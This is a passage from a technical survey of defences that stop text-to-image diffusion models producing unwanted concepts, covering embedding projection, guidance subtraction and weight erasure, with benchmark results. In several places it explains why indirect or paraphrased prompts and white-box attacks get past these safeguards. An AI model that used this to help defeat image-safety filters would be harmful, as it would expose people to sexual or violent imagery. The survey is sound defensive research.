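where $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the prompt with all of its tokens projected. A prompt full of the concept changes a lot under projection, so its cosine is low and the edit lasts longer. The range is narrow, though. A cosine of 1 gives $t'=5$ and a cosine of −1 gives 8.8, so the edit always lasts between five and nine steps, and the original embeddings guide all the others. This can work only if the first few steps largely settle what the picture shows. Yoon and colleagues do cite evidence that some steps contribute more to harmful content than others. In their tests the rule improved image quality slightly but raised the success of one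 attack from 42% to 46%. A further component, which damps coarse image features that the modified prompt strengthens, brought it down to 38%.

### What a linear projection leaves in place

Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates, one each for the keyword "zebra", horses, and black-and-white stripes. The concept direction is then $(1,0,0)$. A prompt has two tokens, "zebra" and a word for a striped pony, with the invented embeddings $a=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $b=(0.1,0.7,0.7)$.

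Without $a$, only $b$ remains, and its part outside the concept direction is $(0,0.7,0.7)$, with length 0.99. Without $b$, only $a$ remains, and its part outside is $(0,0.8,0)$, with length 0.8. The first length is more than 1% above the second, so SAFREE flags $a$ and not $b$. Removing the concept from $a$ gives $(0,0.8,0)$, a plain horse, as intended.

The problem is $b$, whose cosine with the concept is only about 0.1. Even if the method had flagged $b$, the projection would therefore have barely changed it, giving $(0,0.7,0.7)$. A horse with black-and-white stripes is a zebra, so the denoiser may well produce one from the two remaining coordinates.

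The defender could add the direction $(0,1,1)$ to the subspace, which removes $b$ completely but also damages harmless prompts. A plain horse, $(0,1,0)$, becomes $(0,0.5,-0.5)$, which loses half of the horse and points away from stripes. No choice of subspace avoids this, because a projection is linear. If it leaves "horse" and "stripes" unchanged, it also leaves their sum unchanged. The denoiser isn't linear and can turn the sum of two harmless concepts into something that neither contains. Longer keyword lists therefore help with synonyms, but against indirect descriptions they can remove more harm only by also removing more harmless detail.

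SAFREE's outer projection can restore part of the concept that the inner projection removed. The embeddings $a$ and $b$ span a plane that does not contain $(0,0.8,0)$. The outer projection moves the token to the closest point in that plane, about $(0.31,0.57,0.19)$, which restores roughly half of the removed concept component. The same can happen with real prompts, because CLIP's embeddings have 768 entries and a prompt has at most 77 tokens, too few to span the whole space. How much of the concept returns depends on the other words in the prompt.

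In practice, SAFREE still cut the share of I2P prompts that led to nudity from 17.8% to 3.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though four sets of attack prompts succeeded between 11% and 59% of the time. The method needs no access to the denoiser's weights, so Yoon and colleagues could also apply it to newer models. On CogVideoX, a video generator, it cut the share of unsafe videos from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 80% to 59% for violent ones.

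Their test on artists' styles shows the loss of harmless detail. When they suppressed Van Gogh, the language model GPT-4o recognised his style in 35% of the images meant to have it, down from 95%. Recognition of other artists' styles fell only from 95% to 85%, but the images in those styles differed far more from the undefended model's output than under any competing method. Their distance on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, was 0.31, against at most 0.13 for the other methods.

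In a test with 100 denoising steps, SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image, about 45% longer than models with edited weights, which took about 6.8 seconds and need no extra work at run time. Most of the extra time probably comes from the damping component, which needs the denoiser's features for both versions of the prompt.

### Subtracting the concept from the whole prompt

Editing single tokens has another weakness: the end token and other words also carry traces of "zebra", because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, argue that the denoiser can rebuild a concept from these traces. Their method, also called Semantic Surgery, therefore treats the whole sequence of token embeddings as one vector $e$ and edits all of it at once. The direction to remove is the difference between the embedding of the concept's name and that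 of an empty prompt:

$$\Delta=\phi(\text{concept})-\phi(\text{empty}),\qquad \hat\rho=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos(e,\Delta)-\beta}{\gamma}\right),\qquad e'=e-\hat\rho\,\Delta .$$

The score $\hat\rho$ estimates whether the concept is present in the prompt. The defender sets $\beta$ for each task by comparing cosines for prompts with and without the concept, and $\gamma$ is 0.02. A cosine 0.04 above $\beta$ gives a score of 0.88, and one 0.04 below gives 0.12. The method leaves the prompt unchanged if the score is under 0.5, so the edit begins at half strength when the cosine reaches $\beta$.

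A projection removes exactly as much of the direction as the vector contains, whereas Semantic Surgery subtracts up to one full copy of $\Delta$, regardless of how much the prompt contained. In the three-dimensional example, subtracting $(1,0,0)$ from $(0.6,0.8,0)$ gives $(-0.4,0.8,0)$, so the first component overshoots zero. Overshooting may help counteract traces of the concept elsewhere, but it may also push the image away from things that only resemble the concept. The edit still acts along a single direction, so the "striped pony" prompt keeps its horse and stripe components.

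If a prompt contains several concepts to remove, such as gulls and sparrows, subtracting a vector for each would remove their shared bird features twice. Xiong and colleagues instead join the names of all detected concepts into one phrase, embed it, and subtract the resulting direction once, using the highest individual score as the strength.

Removing a concept from the prompt's embedding is not always enough, because the denoiser has learned which things appear together. A prompt that mentions a road may still produce trees after the edit has completely removed "tree". Semantic Surgery therefore has an optional second pass. If a detector finds an unwanted concept in the finished image, the method adds that concept to those it subtracts and generates the image again. The embedding edit needs only a few passes through the text encoder, but each flagged image requires another full generation.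 Xiong and colleagues report that the average time on safety benchmarks is still comparable to that of other training-free methods.

Semantic Surgery's results are among the best for run-time suppression. On the full I2P set, NudeNet detected 751 exposed body parts in the undefended model's images, 82 with SAFREE and one with Semantic Surgery. In tests of Semantic Surgery on ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and birds, the suppressed object appeared for 1.5% of simple prompts and 2.0% of paraphrases, such as a description of a jetliner without the word "airplane". The model still drew the other nine objects correctly 85.6% of the time, against 87.3% without the defence.

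The second pass was active in all of these tests, and Xiong and colleagues call it instrumental for the nudity result. The figures therefore measure an embedding edit combined with an image filter that triggers a retry, and don't show how well the subtraction would work alone. The paraphrases are also fairly direct. CLIP presumably places "jetliner" close to "airplane", which is much easier than linking a metaphor to its meaning.

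The method's effect on images generated from ordinary captions depends on the suppressed concept. When it suppressed 100 artists' styles, the FID and CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions were identical to the undefended model's, which suggests that the presence score never triggered an edit. When it suppressed nudity, the FID improved from 14.04 to 12.2, but the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.75, meaning that the images matched their captions slightly less well. Some harmless captions must have been close enough to the concept to trigger an edit.

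### Projecting only the prompts that a classifier flags

Alibaba's system uses its prompt classifier, described in the previous section, to decide which prompts to edit. The classifier grades sexual and gory content from 0 to 5 and also checks for five banned cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts, passes the harmless ones unchanged, and sends those in between to an embedding edit called SAGE. According to *InGuard*, the edit projects out only the concepts that the classifier detected, from a list of 34 English and Chinese terms.

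SAGE follows SAFREE's procedure with several changes. It replaces the yes-or-no decision about each token with a gradual one. If $r_i$ is the token's distance $d_i$ divided by the average of the other distances, the new embedding is

$$\tilde p_i=(1-g_i)\,p_i+g_i\,\hat p_i,\qquad g_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-1-\alpha}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the projected embedding. SAFREE leaves a token with $r_i=1.009$ alone and projects one with $r_i=1.011$ completely. SAGE changes both by nearly the same amount. The spread $\tau$ takes one value above the threshold and another below it.

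SAGE also reverses the order of the two projections, so that it removes the concept last. In the two-token example, this order gives $(0,0.8,0)$ for "zebra", and the concept component does not return. But the result can lie outside the span of the prompt's embeddings, which SAFREE was designed to avoid. Finally, SAGE uses the edited embeddings at every denoising step instead of only the first few.

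The researchers set the edit strength $\alpha$ separately for each model and category, using values between −0.05 and 0.06. A lower $\alpha$ means a stronger edit. They compared SAGE with SAFREE on five recent models, using the same flagged prompts. Depending on the model, SAGE turned 30% to 68% of the unsafe images into safe ones, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. SAGE also altered fewer harmless images, 1.2% to 7.5% compared with 2.6% to 10.0%. Part of SAGE's advantage may come from tuning $\alpha$ for each model.

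Even so, SAGE failed on 70% of the unsafe images from HunyuanImage 2.1 and on about a third of those from the model where it did best. The high safety rates of Alibaba's complete system therefore rely heavily on blocking by the prompt classifier and by a detector that checks the half-finished image. SAFREE's weak results also show that its success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not guarantee success on current models, whose text encoders are large language models with several billion parameters.

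The edit also takes more compute with those encoders. SAFREE averages embeddings that it has already computed, but SAGE replaces each word in turn and encodes the prompt again, so a flagged prompt of 50 tokens needs about 50 extra encodings. SAGE skips the edit for unflagged prompts, which saves compute but leaves a disguised prompt unchanged if the classifier grades it as harmless. The classifier also identifies at most one banned character per prompt, so if a prompt describes two, SAGE may leave one in the image.

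### Subtraction in the guidance

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced together with the I2P prompts, predates all of these methods and subtracts the concept at a different point. It leaves the prompt's embeddings as they are and adds a term to the guided noise prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ at each step:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\tilde\epsilon-\gamma\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

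Here $h$ is text describing the unwanted content, and the bracket is the direction in which that text would move the latent. The weight $\gamma$ has a separate value for each entry of the latent, which is zero unless the generation is already moving that entry towards the concept. A negative prompt instead pushes every entry away from the concept at every step, whether or not the image contains the concept.

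Subtracting during image generation has an advantage over editing the embeddings. The embedding of the striped pony is far from that of "zebra", so comparing the two texts will not reveal a problem. But the denoiser's noise predictions for the two may be similar, since both lead to a black-and-white striped animal, and the safety term would then take effect. The safety term depends on what the denoiser does with the words, including the non-linear combinations that a projection misses.

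The method runs the denoiser three times at each step, instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs. Yoon and colleagues timed it at 9.82 seconds per image, almost the same as SAFREE.

The method has four strength settings, and none works well on both attack prompts and ordinary captions. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested them on 151 attack prompts for nudity. At the weakest setting, 74% of the images showed full nudity, the same as without a defence. At the strongest, 26% did. On ordinary captions, however, moving from the weakest to the strongest setting worsened the FID from 11.1 to 18.5 and the CLIP score from 0.264 to 0.244.

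Kil and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single text $h$. "Sexual content" covers bodies, acts and poses, and one embedding for all of them gives an imprecise direction. Steering weakly along it removes none of them, while steering strongly also removes much harmless content. On I2P prompts about self-harm, 87% of the images generated under the strongest setting were no longer related to the subject. A classifier that only detects harm would count these images as successes.

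### Guidance by example and by region

Kil and colleagues' own method keeps the subtraction in the guidance but divides the concept into smaller parts, called families. Each family has keywords, a few example images and an anchor, which is the harmless alternative the method redirects the family to. For instance, the anchor for "naked body" is "clothed body". A language model drafted the families and keywords, and the researchers edited them lightly.

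During generation the method makes three decisions:

- **When to act.** At each step it computes the cosine between the direction in which the prompt moves the latent and the direction in which the harmful concept would move it. Once the cosine exceeds a threshold, between 0.35 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the guidance switches on and stays on.
- **Where to act.** The method feeds each family's keywords and example images through the cross-attention layers to see which locations respond. It assigns every location to the family with the strongest response, which gives a soft mask $M_f$ for each family $f$.
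- **How to act.** It adds $s\sum_f M_f\odot(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}})$ to the noise prediction, where $d_f^{\text{safe}}$ and $d_f^{\text{harm}}$ are the directions for the anchor and the harmful keywords. The scale $s$ was between 7.5 and 30.

Example images help with prompts that avoid harmful words, because the masks can respond to what an area of the picture looks like. Without the example images, the share of safe images fell from 58% to 35% for self-harm and from 67% to 55% for hate, but did not fall for harassment.

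The results below use the 60 I2P prompts in each category that had scored worst on the Q16 classifier. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, sorted the images into safe, partly harmful, fully harmful and irrelevant. Each cell shows the percentage of safe or partly harmful images, followed by the percentage of irrelevant ones.

| Category | No defence | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | SAFREE | Example-based guidance |
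|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68 / 3 | 87 / 13 | 83 / 13 | 98 / 0 |
| Violence | 37 / 2 | 68 / 27 | 73 / 2 | 88 / 7 |
| Self-harm | 43 / 2 | 5 / 87 | 37 / 2 | 58 / 13 |
| Shocking | 15 / 0 | 27 / 0 | 82 / 2 | 93 / 3 |
| Illegal activity | 32 / 3 | 42 / 43 | 35 / 3 | 47 / 38 |
| Harassment | 25 / 2 | 18 / 57 | 28 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| Hate | 25 / 2 | 30 / 40 | 43 / 2 | 67 / 17 |

SAFREE works for sexual, violent and shocking content, which has an obvious vocabulary. It barely changes images for self-harm, illegal activity and harassment, as expected of keyword projection when prompts are indirect. Safe Latent Diffusion changes images too much and often loses the subject altogether. Example-based guidance is the best in every row, but it can also over-correct, producing irrelevant images for illegal activity.

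Four limitations make the method's lead somewhat less convincing. Counting partly harmful images as acceptable makes its results look better in some rows. For self-harm, only 10% of its images were fully safe and 48% were partly harmful. Its largest gains over SAFREE include those for harassment and hate, where human raters agreed with the vision-language model on only 70% and 79% of images, compared with 93% for sexual content. The researchers also tuned the settings for each concept on held-out prompts. Each table cell covers 60 prompts, so a five-point gap is a difference of three images.

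A service will usually want to suppress all seven categories together. Doing so hardly changed the average for example-based guidance, which went from 73.6% to 73.1%, but lowered SAFREE's from 54.5% to 41.9%. Kil and colleagues attribute this drop largely to irrelevant images, which rose from 2% to 53% for harassment. For shocking content, however, the share of fully harmful images also rose, from 17% to 68%, so irrelevant images can't be the whole explanation. A subspace built from seven keyword lists may also make the distances $d_i$ more alike, so that SAFREE no longer flags the right tokens.

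The better results require extra denoiser passes for the families, so generating an image takes about 5.3 times as long as with no defence. Kil and colleagues found that using 10 denoising steps instead of 50 gave a speedup of 3.1 to 3.3 times, with safety rates still at least as high as those of the other run-time methods at 50 steps. Safety rates don't measure how good the images made with fewer steps look. Each new concept also needs its own families, anchors and thresholds, which take considerably more work than SAFREE's list of keywords.

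## Changing the model's weights so that a concept no longer appears

A model that users will run themselves can be retrained on cleaned data to remove a concept, but this takes a lot of compute and may not remove the concept completely. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images. It still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Concept erasure instead edits a finished model, which takes between a few seconds and a few hours.

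Much of the later work builds on two methods from 2023. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the denoiser to steer away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new cross-attention weights directly, without training.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD turns the idea behind negative prompts into a training target. It uses two copies of the denoiser: the frozen original, with weights $\theta^*$, and a copy with weights $\theta$ that it trains. When the prompt is the concept $c$, for example "zebra", the copy learns to predict

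$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the word "zebra" makes to the prediction, as in ordinary guidance, and $\eta$ sets how far the copy should move in the opposite direction. Suppose again that one entry of the original model's prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. For $\eta=1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$. The user's software then applies guidance. With a scale of 5, and if the copy still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, the result is $0.2 + 5(-0.1 - 0.2) = -1.3$, where the original model gave 1.7.

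Gandikota and colleagues derive the formula above from the goal of having the new model generate an image $x$ with probability proportional to $P(x)/P(c\mid x)^{\eta}$, so that an image becomes rarer the more clearly it shows the concept. They take the gradient of the logarithm and apply Bayes' rule, which gives the formula because a denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient.

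Training needs no image dataset. In each of 1,000 updates, the copy partly denoises an image for the prompt "zebra", and the frozen original makes its two predictions for that partly denoised image. The update then adjusts the copy's weights to bring the copy's prediction closer to the target.

The result depends heavily on which weights are trained. One variant, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so its effect depends on the prompt naming the concept. This suits an artist's style, and erasing Van Gogh this way left other painters' styles almost unchanged. The other variant, ESD-u, trains all the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This suits nudity, because many I2P prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity.

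ESD-u with $\eta=1$ reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a cut of 83%, but it also lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising $\eta$ to 3 removed 88% of the nudity and lowered accuracy by 14%, and raising it to 10 removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. The last few percentage points of suppression therefore reduced accuracy far more than the earlier ones.

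Whole categories of object were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time. On average, the classifier's recognition rate for the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, but its rate for the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. After they erased "church", the model still drew churches, mostly without crosses, and the classifier recognised a church in 54% of the images.

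*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that a white-box attack obtained nudity from an ESD model in 75% of attempts, compared with 78% for the undefended model. This contradicts the ESD researchers' 2023 claim that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights.

### Unified Concept Editing

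UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, replaces each of the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, here written $W_0$, with a new one that treats an erased concept as if it were its anchor. The defender lists the embeddings $c_i$ to erase, an anchor $a_i$ for each, and the embeddings $p_j$ to preserve. The new matrix minimises

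$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0a_i\|^2+\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2 .$$

This is a least-squares problem, so the best $W$ has an exact formula:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_0a_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and so 32 matrices to edit. The edit takes less than a minute and requires only the text encoder and the matrices.

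An invented example in two dimensions shows how the edit can damage other concepts. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The concept to erase is "zebra", at $(1,0)$, and its anchor is "horse", at $(0,1)$. The defender preserves "donkey", at $(0.6,0.8)$, and doesn't think of "okapi", at $(0.8,0.6)$. The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

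The third column of the table below shows the results of applying this matrix to all four concepts. The last column shows the results when the defender also preserves "horse".

| Concept | Original output | Donkey preserved | Donkey and horse preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (erased) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Donkey | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) |
| Horse (anchor) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.76) |
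| Okapi (unlisted) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.29, 1.11) |

In the first edit, the zebra becomes a horse and the donkey stays a donkey, exactly as requested. But the okapi loses almost half of its first component and becomes more like a horse. The horse comes out mostly as a zebra, because nothing in the objective protected it.

If the horse must be preserved as well, the three requirements can't all be met. The donkey's embedding is 0.6 times the zebra's plus 0.8 times the horse's, so any matrix that maps both the zebra and the horse to $(0,1)$ must map the donkey to $(0,1.4)$. Least squares spreads the error across the three requirements, so it only partly erases the zebra and changes both preserved animals.

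Real embeddings have 768 entries, which leaves more room. But the second bracket in the formula then cannot be inverted if the list has fewer than 768 embeddings. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that a third term in the objective, which penalises any change to the matrix, solves this problem. With this term, UCE no longer meets even compatible demands exactly.

In their own tests, UCE's developers erased the same ten objects one at a time. Recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6% on average, and recognition of the other nine stayed at about 80%, without a preservation list. The developers also tested how many of 1,000 artists UCE could erase at once while preserving the rest. The scores are for COCO captions.

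| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Once UCE has erased somewhere between 100 and 500 artists, the model stops producing usable images of anything. UCE was also less effective than ESD-u against nudity, probably because it changes only how the denoiser processes the prompt. It cut NudeNet's detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test.

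### Choosing the anchor

ESD trains the model to move away from a concept but doesn't specify an anchor, which is what the model should produce instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated and to disturb the layout of other images. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method that Kumari and colleagues published in 2023, trains the denoiser to respond to "zebra" as it would to an anchor such as "animal". UCE typically uses a general word such as "art" as the anchor for a painter and the empty prompt for nudity.

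In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such general anchors are a good choice. They picked 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time, using the empty prompt as the anchor, and measured how often a classifier still recognised each of the others in 500 images. They represented the results as a graph whose nodes are the concepts and whose edge weights show how much erasing one concept damages another.

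Erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but barely affected vehicles and buildings. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. The model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most others. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two concepts affected in this way were the bell cote and the projector. A defender checking for collateral damage should therefore test both close relatives of the erased concept and things the original model often failed to draw recognisably.

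Bui and colleagues next erased the same concept with seven anchors. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but failed to erase the target, since a "waste collection vehicle" looks just like a garbage truck. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the anchors that did erase the target, closely related concepts, such as another spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck, did the least damage. This is probably because replacing one spaniel with another changes the weights less than replacing it with nothing.

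Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such an anchor $a$ automatically during training:

$$\min_\theta\max_a\ \big\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\big\|^2 .$$

The search for $a$ makes both terms large. A large first term means that the anchor looks different from the concept, which rules out synonyms. The second term is largest for the anchor that the edit disturbs most, usually a near neighbour of the concept. Training the weights $\theta$ then makes both terms small, which redirects the concept to that neighbour and repairs the damage to the neighbour. The anchor can also be a mixture of several words from a vocabulary.

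Bui and colleagues compared the methods by erasing five of the ten objects at once. The table gives the average over four such tests.

| Method | Images without the erased objects | Images in which the classifier recognised the other five |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 98.1% | 73.6% |

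UCE looks far worse here than in its developers' tests, which erased one object at a time. The choice of anchors and preservation lists may also explain some of the difference. Each of these papers reports that its own method is the best overall, so a defender should repeat the test with the concepts that matter to them.

Replacing a concept with a near neighbour isn't always acceptable. The closest anchor for a named person is presumably another person, who may object just as much. For nudity, the search passed through anchors such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". The edited model still drew bare feet more often than its competitors did, and NudeNet counts those too.

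### Protecting listed concepts exactly

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (CVPR 2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues start from the conflict between the donkey, the zebra and the horse. They prove that when a preserved embedding is sufficiently correlated with the erased one, UCE must change the preserved embedding's output by at least a fixed fraction of the change it makes to the erased concept's. Their method replaces the compromise with a strict rule and works in two steps.

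The first step computes the anchor. The defender lists safe concepts, and the method projects the erased concept's embedding onto their span, which gives the closest available mixture of safe concepts. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' finding that close anchors do less damage. The second step looks for a change $\Delta W$ to the matrix that satisfies

$$\Delta W\,p_j=0\quad\text{for every preserved } p_j,$$

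so the new matrix gives exactly the old output for all of them. The change can act only on directions at right angles to the preserved embeddings. Within this limit, the method sends the erased concept to its anchor, again with an exact formula.

In the two-dimensional example, with only "donkey" preserved, the one permitted direction is $(0.8,-0.6)$, and the result is the same matrix that UCE gave. If the defender also preserves "horse", the two embeddings span the whole plane, so no direction remains and "zebra" is not erased. UCE would instead compromise both the erasure and the preservation slightly. With 768 dimensions, this is a problem only for long lists of preserved concepts. For those, Zhang and colleagues protect only the strongest directions of the list, which makes the preservation approximate again but with a known bound on the error.

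When one object at a time was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of the erased object fell from 85.9% to 0.8% on average, and recognition of the other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, recognition of the erased object fell to 7.8%, and recognition of the others fell by 6.7 points. With ESD, the figures were 7.2% and 19.5 points. The other objects are still slightly affected because the guarantee covers only the exact vectors on the list, and in a real prompt the vector for "donkey" also contains information about the word's position and the words around it.

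These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones because Zhang and colleagues merged categories that look alike, such as "cassette player" and "tape player". The unedited model scored 78% for cassette players in their test but 15.6% in the ESD tests, where the classifier apparently put most of the pictures in another category. An object's near-zero score after erasure is little evidence that the erasure worked if the score was already that low before.

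The double projection took 7.4 seconds on one graphics card and UCE 7.2 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for ESD and 91 minutes for Adaptive Guided Erasure. With an edit this fast, a defender can try several anchors and preservation lists and keep the best.

### Erasing many concepts and adding switchable modules

Developers often want to remove many concepts, such as the faces of public figures. Repeating a fine-tuning method for each concept gradually degrades the model. When Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD on many artists for the UCE paper, 1,000 training steps per artist damaged the model so much that they limited ESD to 1,000 steps in total.

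MACE, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, trains a small adapter for each concept separately. Each adapter, called a LoRA, is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE then fuses the adapters into the model's weights with a closed-form step similar to UCE's, and can erase up to 100 concepts at once. This combines ESD's ability to learn from the denoiser's behaviour with UCE's ability to satisfy many constraints together. EMCID, introduced in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), can make more than 1,000 modifications at once, according to Kim and Qi. It spreads them over several layers to have enough capacity.

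MACE has performed less well in independent tests. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it to erase 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A face classifier then recognised them in only 3.1% of the images, down from 90.9%, and still recognised other celebrities 78.6% of the time, down from 90.1%. But the CLIP score fell from 26.7 to 17.7, and it was already down to 21.2 with only ten celebrities erased. Gong and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and MACE might have done better with other settings.

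A different approach leaves the original weights frozen and attaches a module that acts only when the concept comes up. SPM, by Lyu and colleagues, uses one-dimensional adapters, about the smallest possible. GLoCE combines low-rank components with a gate that limits where they act. Gong and colleagues' own method, GRACE, shows in detail how such a gate can work. It first runs prompts about the concept through the denoiser and finds the $K$ directions in which the features of a layer vary most. During generation it measures how much of the current features $h$ lies in those directions and sets the strength $\gamma$ of the adapter accordingly:

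$$E=\frac{\|V^{\top}h\|}{\|h\|},\qquad \gamma=\sigma\big(40\,(E-\tau)\big),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{K/C}+0.03,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the $K$ directions and $C$ is the number of features in the layer. The square root is the value of $E$ to expect from features that have nothing to do with the concept. For instance, with 4 directions out of 400 the threshold $\tau$ is 0.13. Features with $E=0.03$ then give a strength of 0.02, and features with $E=0.23$ give 0.98. A second factor adjusts the strength over the course of the denoising steps.

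The main advantage of gated modules is that they have little effect on similar concepts. Gong and colleagues erased the cartoon dog Snoopy and compared pictures of Hello Kitty generated before and after. The FID between the two sets was 21 with GRACE, 22 with SPM, 33 with ESD and 87 with MACE. SPM also removed Snoopy more thoroughly than the other three.

If the weights are open, though, users can leave out a separate module, just as they can a safety checker. A developer can merge a plain adapter into the weights before publishing, as MACE does, but cannot merge a gate that has to process each image. Switchable modules therefore fit best on a company's server, where the operator can also switch concepts on and off for different customers.

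### Redirecting concepts in the text encoder

The text encoder is much smaller than the denoiser, and earlier studies had traced visual attributes such as styles largely to the first block of CLIP's text encoder, which makes that block a natural target for editing. Lee, Kim and Hwang pushed the block's output for nudity-related prompts towards random vectors. On the subset of I2P prompts they used, the share that led to nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. The first block apparently handles general visual features that many concepts share.

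Their method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), therefore separates the place where it changes weights from the place where it measures success. It trains only the first block, while the loss depends on the output of the last one:

$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-k\,\hat r_t\big\|^2 .$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's final embedding for token $t$ of a prompt that contains the concept, $\hat r_t$ is a random unit vector and $k$ sets its length. By the last block, the encoder has combined features such as stripes into a specific meaning, so the loss can target "zebra" without suppressing stripes in general. A second version replaces the random vectors with the embeddings of a broader category, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious broader category, so Lee and colleagues form the training target by subtracting a difference vector of the kind used in the Ring-A-Bell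 attack.

The second version of HiRM erased the target object in 96.2% of cases on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 objects, and a classifier still recognised 97.8% of the other objects. ESD erased the target in 92.2% of cases and kept 55.8% of the other objects, while UCE kept 39.4%. HiRM needs 1.6 GB of memory for training, compared with 16.3 GB for ESD, and it can be combined with an edit to the denoiser because it changes a different network.

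Such combinations can degrade concepts that are meant to be kept. Lee and colleagues combined a HiRM encoder that suppressed nudity with a denoiser from which 50 celebrities had been erased. Those celebrities stayed suppressed, but recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept fell from 88.5% to 79.3%.

Editing the text encoder offers little protection when a model's weights are open. OpenAI has published the original CLIP, so a user can download it and replace the edited encoder with it. Lee and colleagues say they intend the method for deployments that a provider or platform controls.

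### Transformer-based and video models

Three differences between the older models and transformer-based ones, such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, hinder the methods above.

- **No separate cross-attention.** Text and image vectors enter the same attention layers and change together from block to block. UCE's formula needs one fixed embedding per concept as the input to each matrix. After the first block, the vector for "zebra" already depends on the picture so far, and no such fixed embedding exists.
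- **More than one text encoder.** If a defender erases a concept in CLIP, the second encoder, T5, may still supply it.
- **A different prediction.** The models learn by flow matching, which means that the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move from noise towards an image) instead of the noise itself.

Despite the last difference, ESD can be adapted to FLUX, as both Lee and colleagues and Gong and colleagues have done. ESD's target only adds and subtracts predictions, which works just as well with velocities, but the original code and its choice of layers don't carry over. Zhang and colleagues cite the last difference when they call ESD incompatible with FLUX, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) cites it when calling ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, but both claims are too strong.

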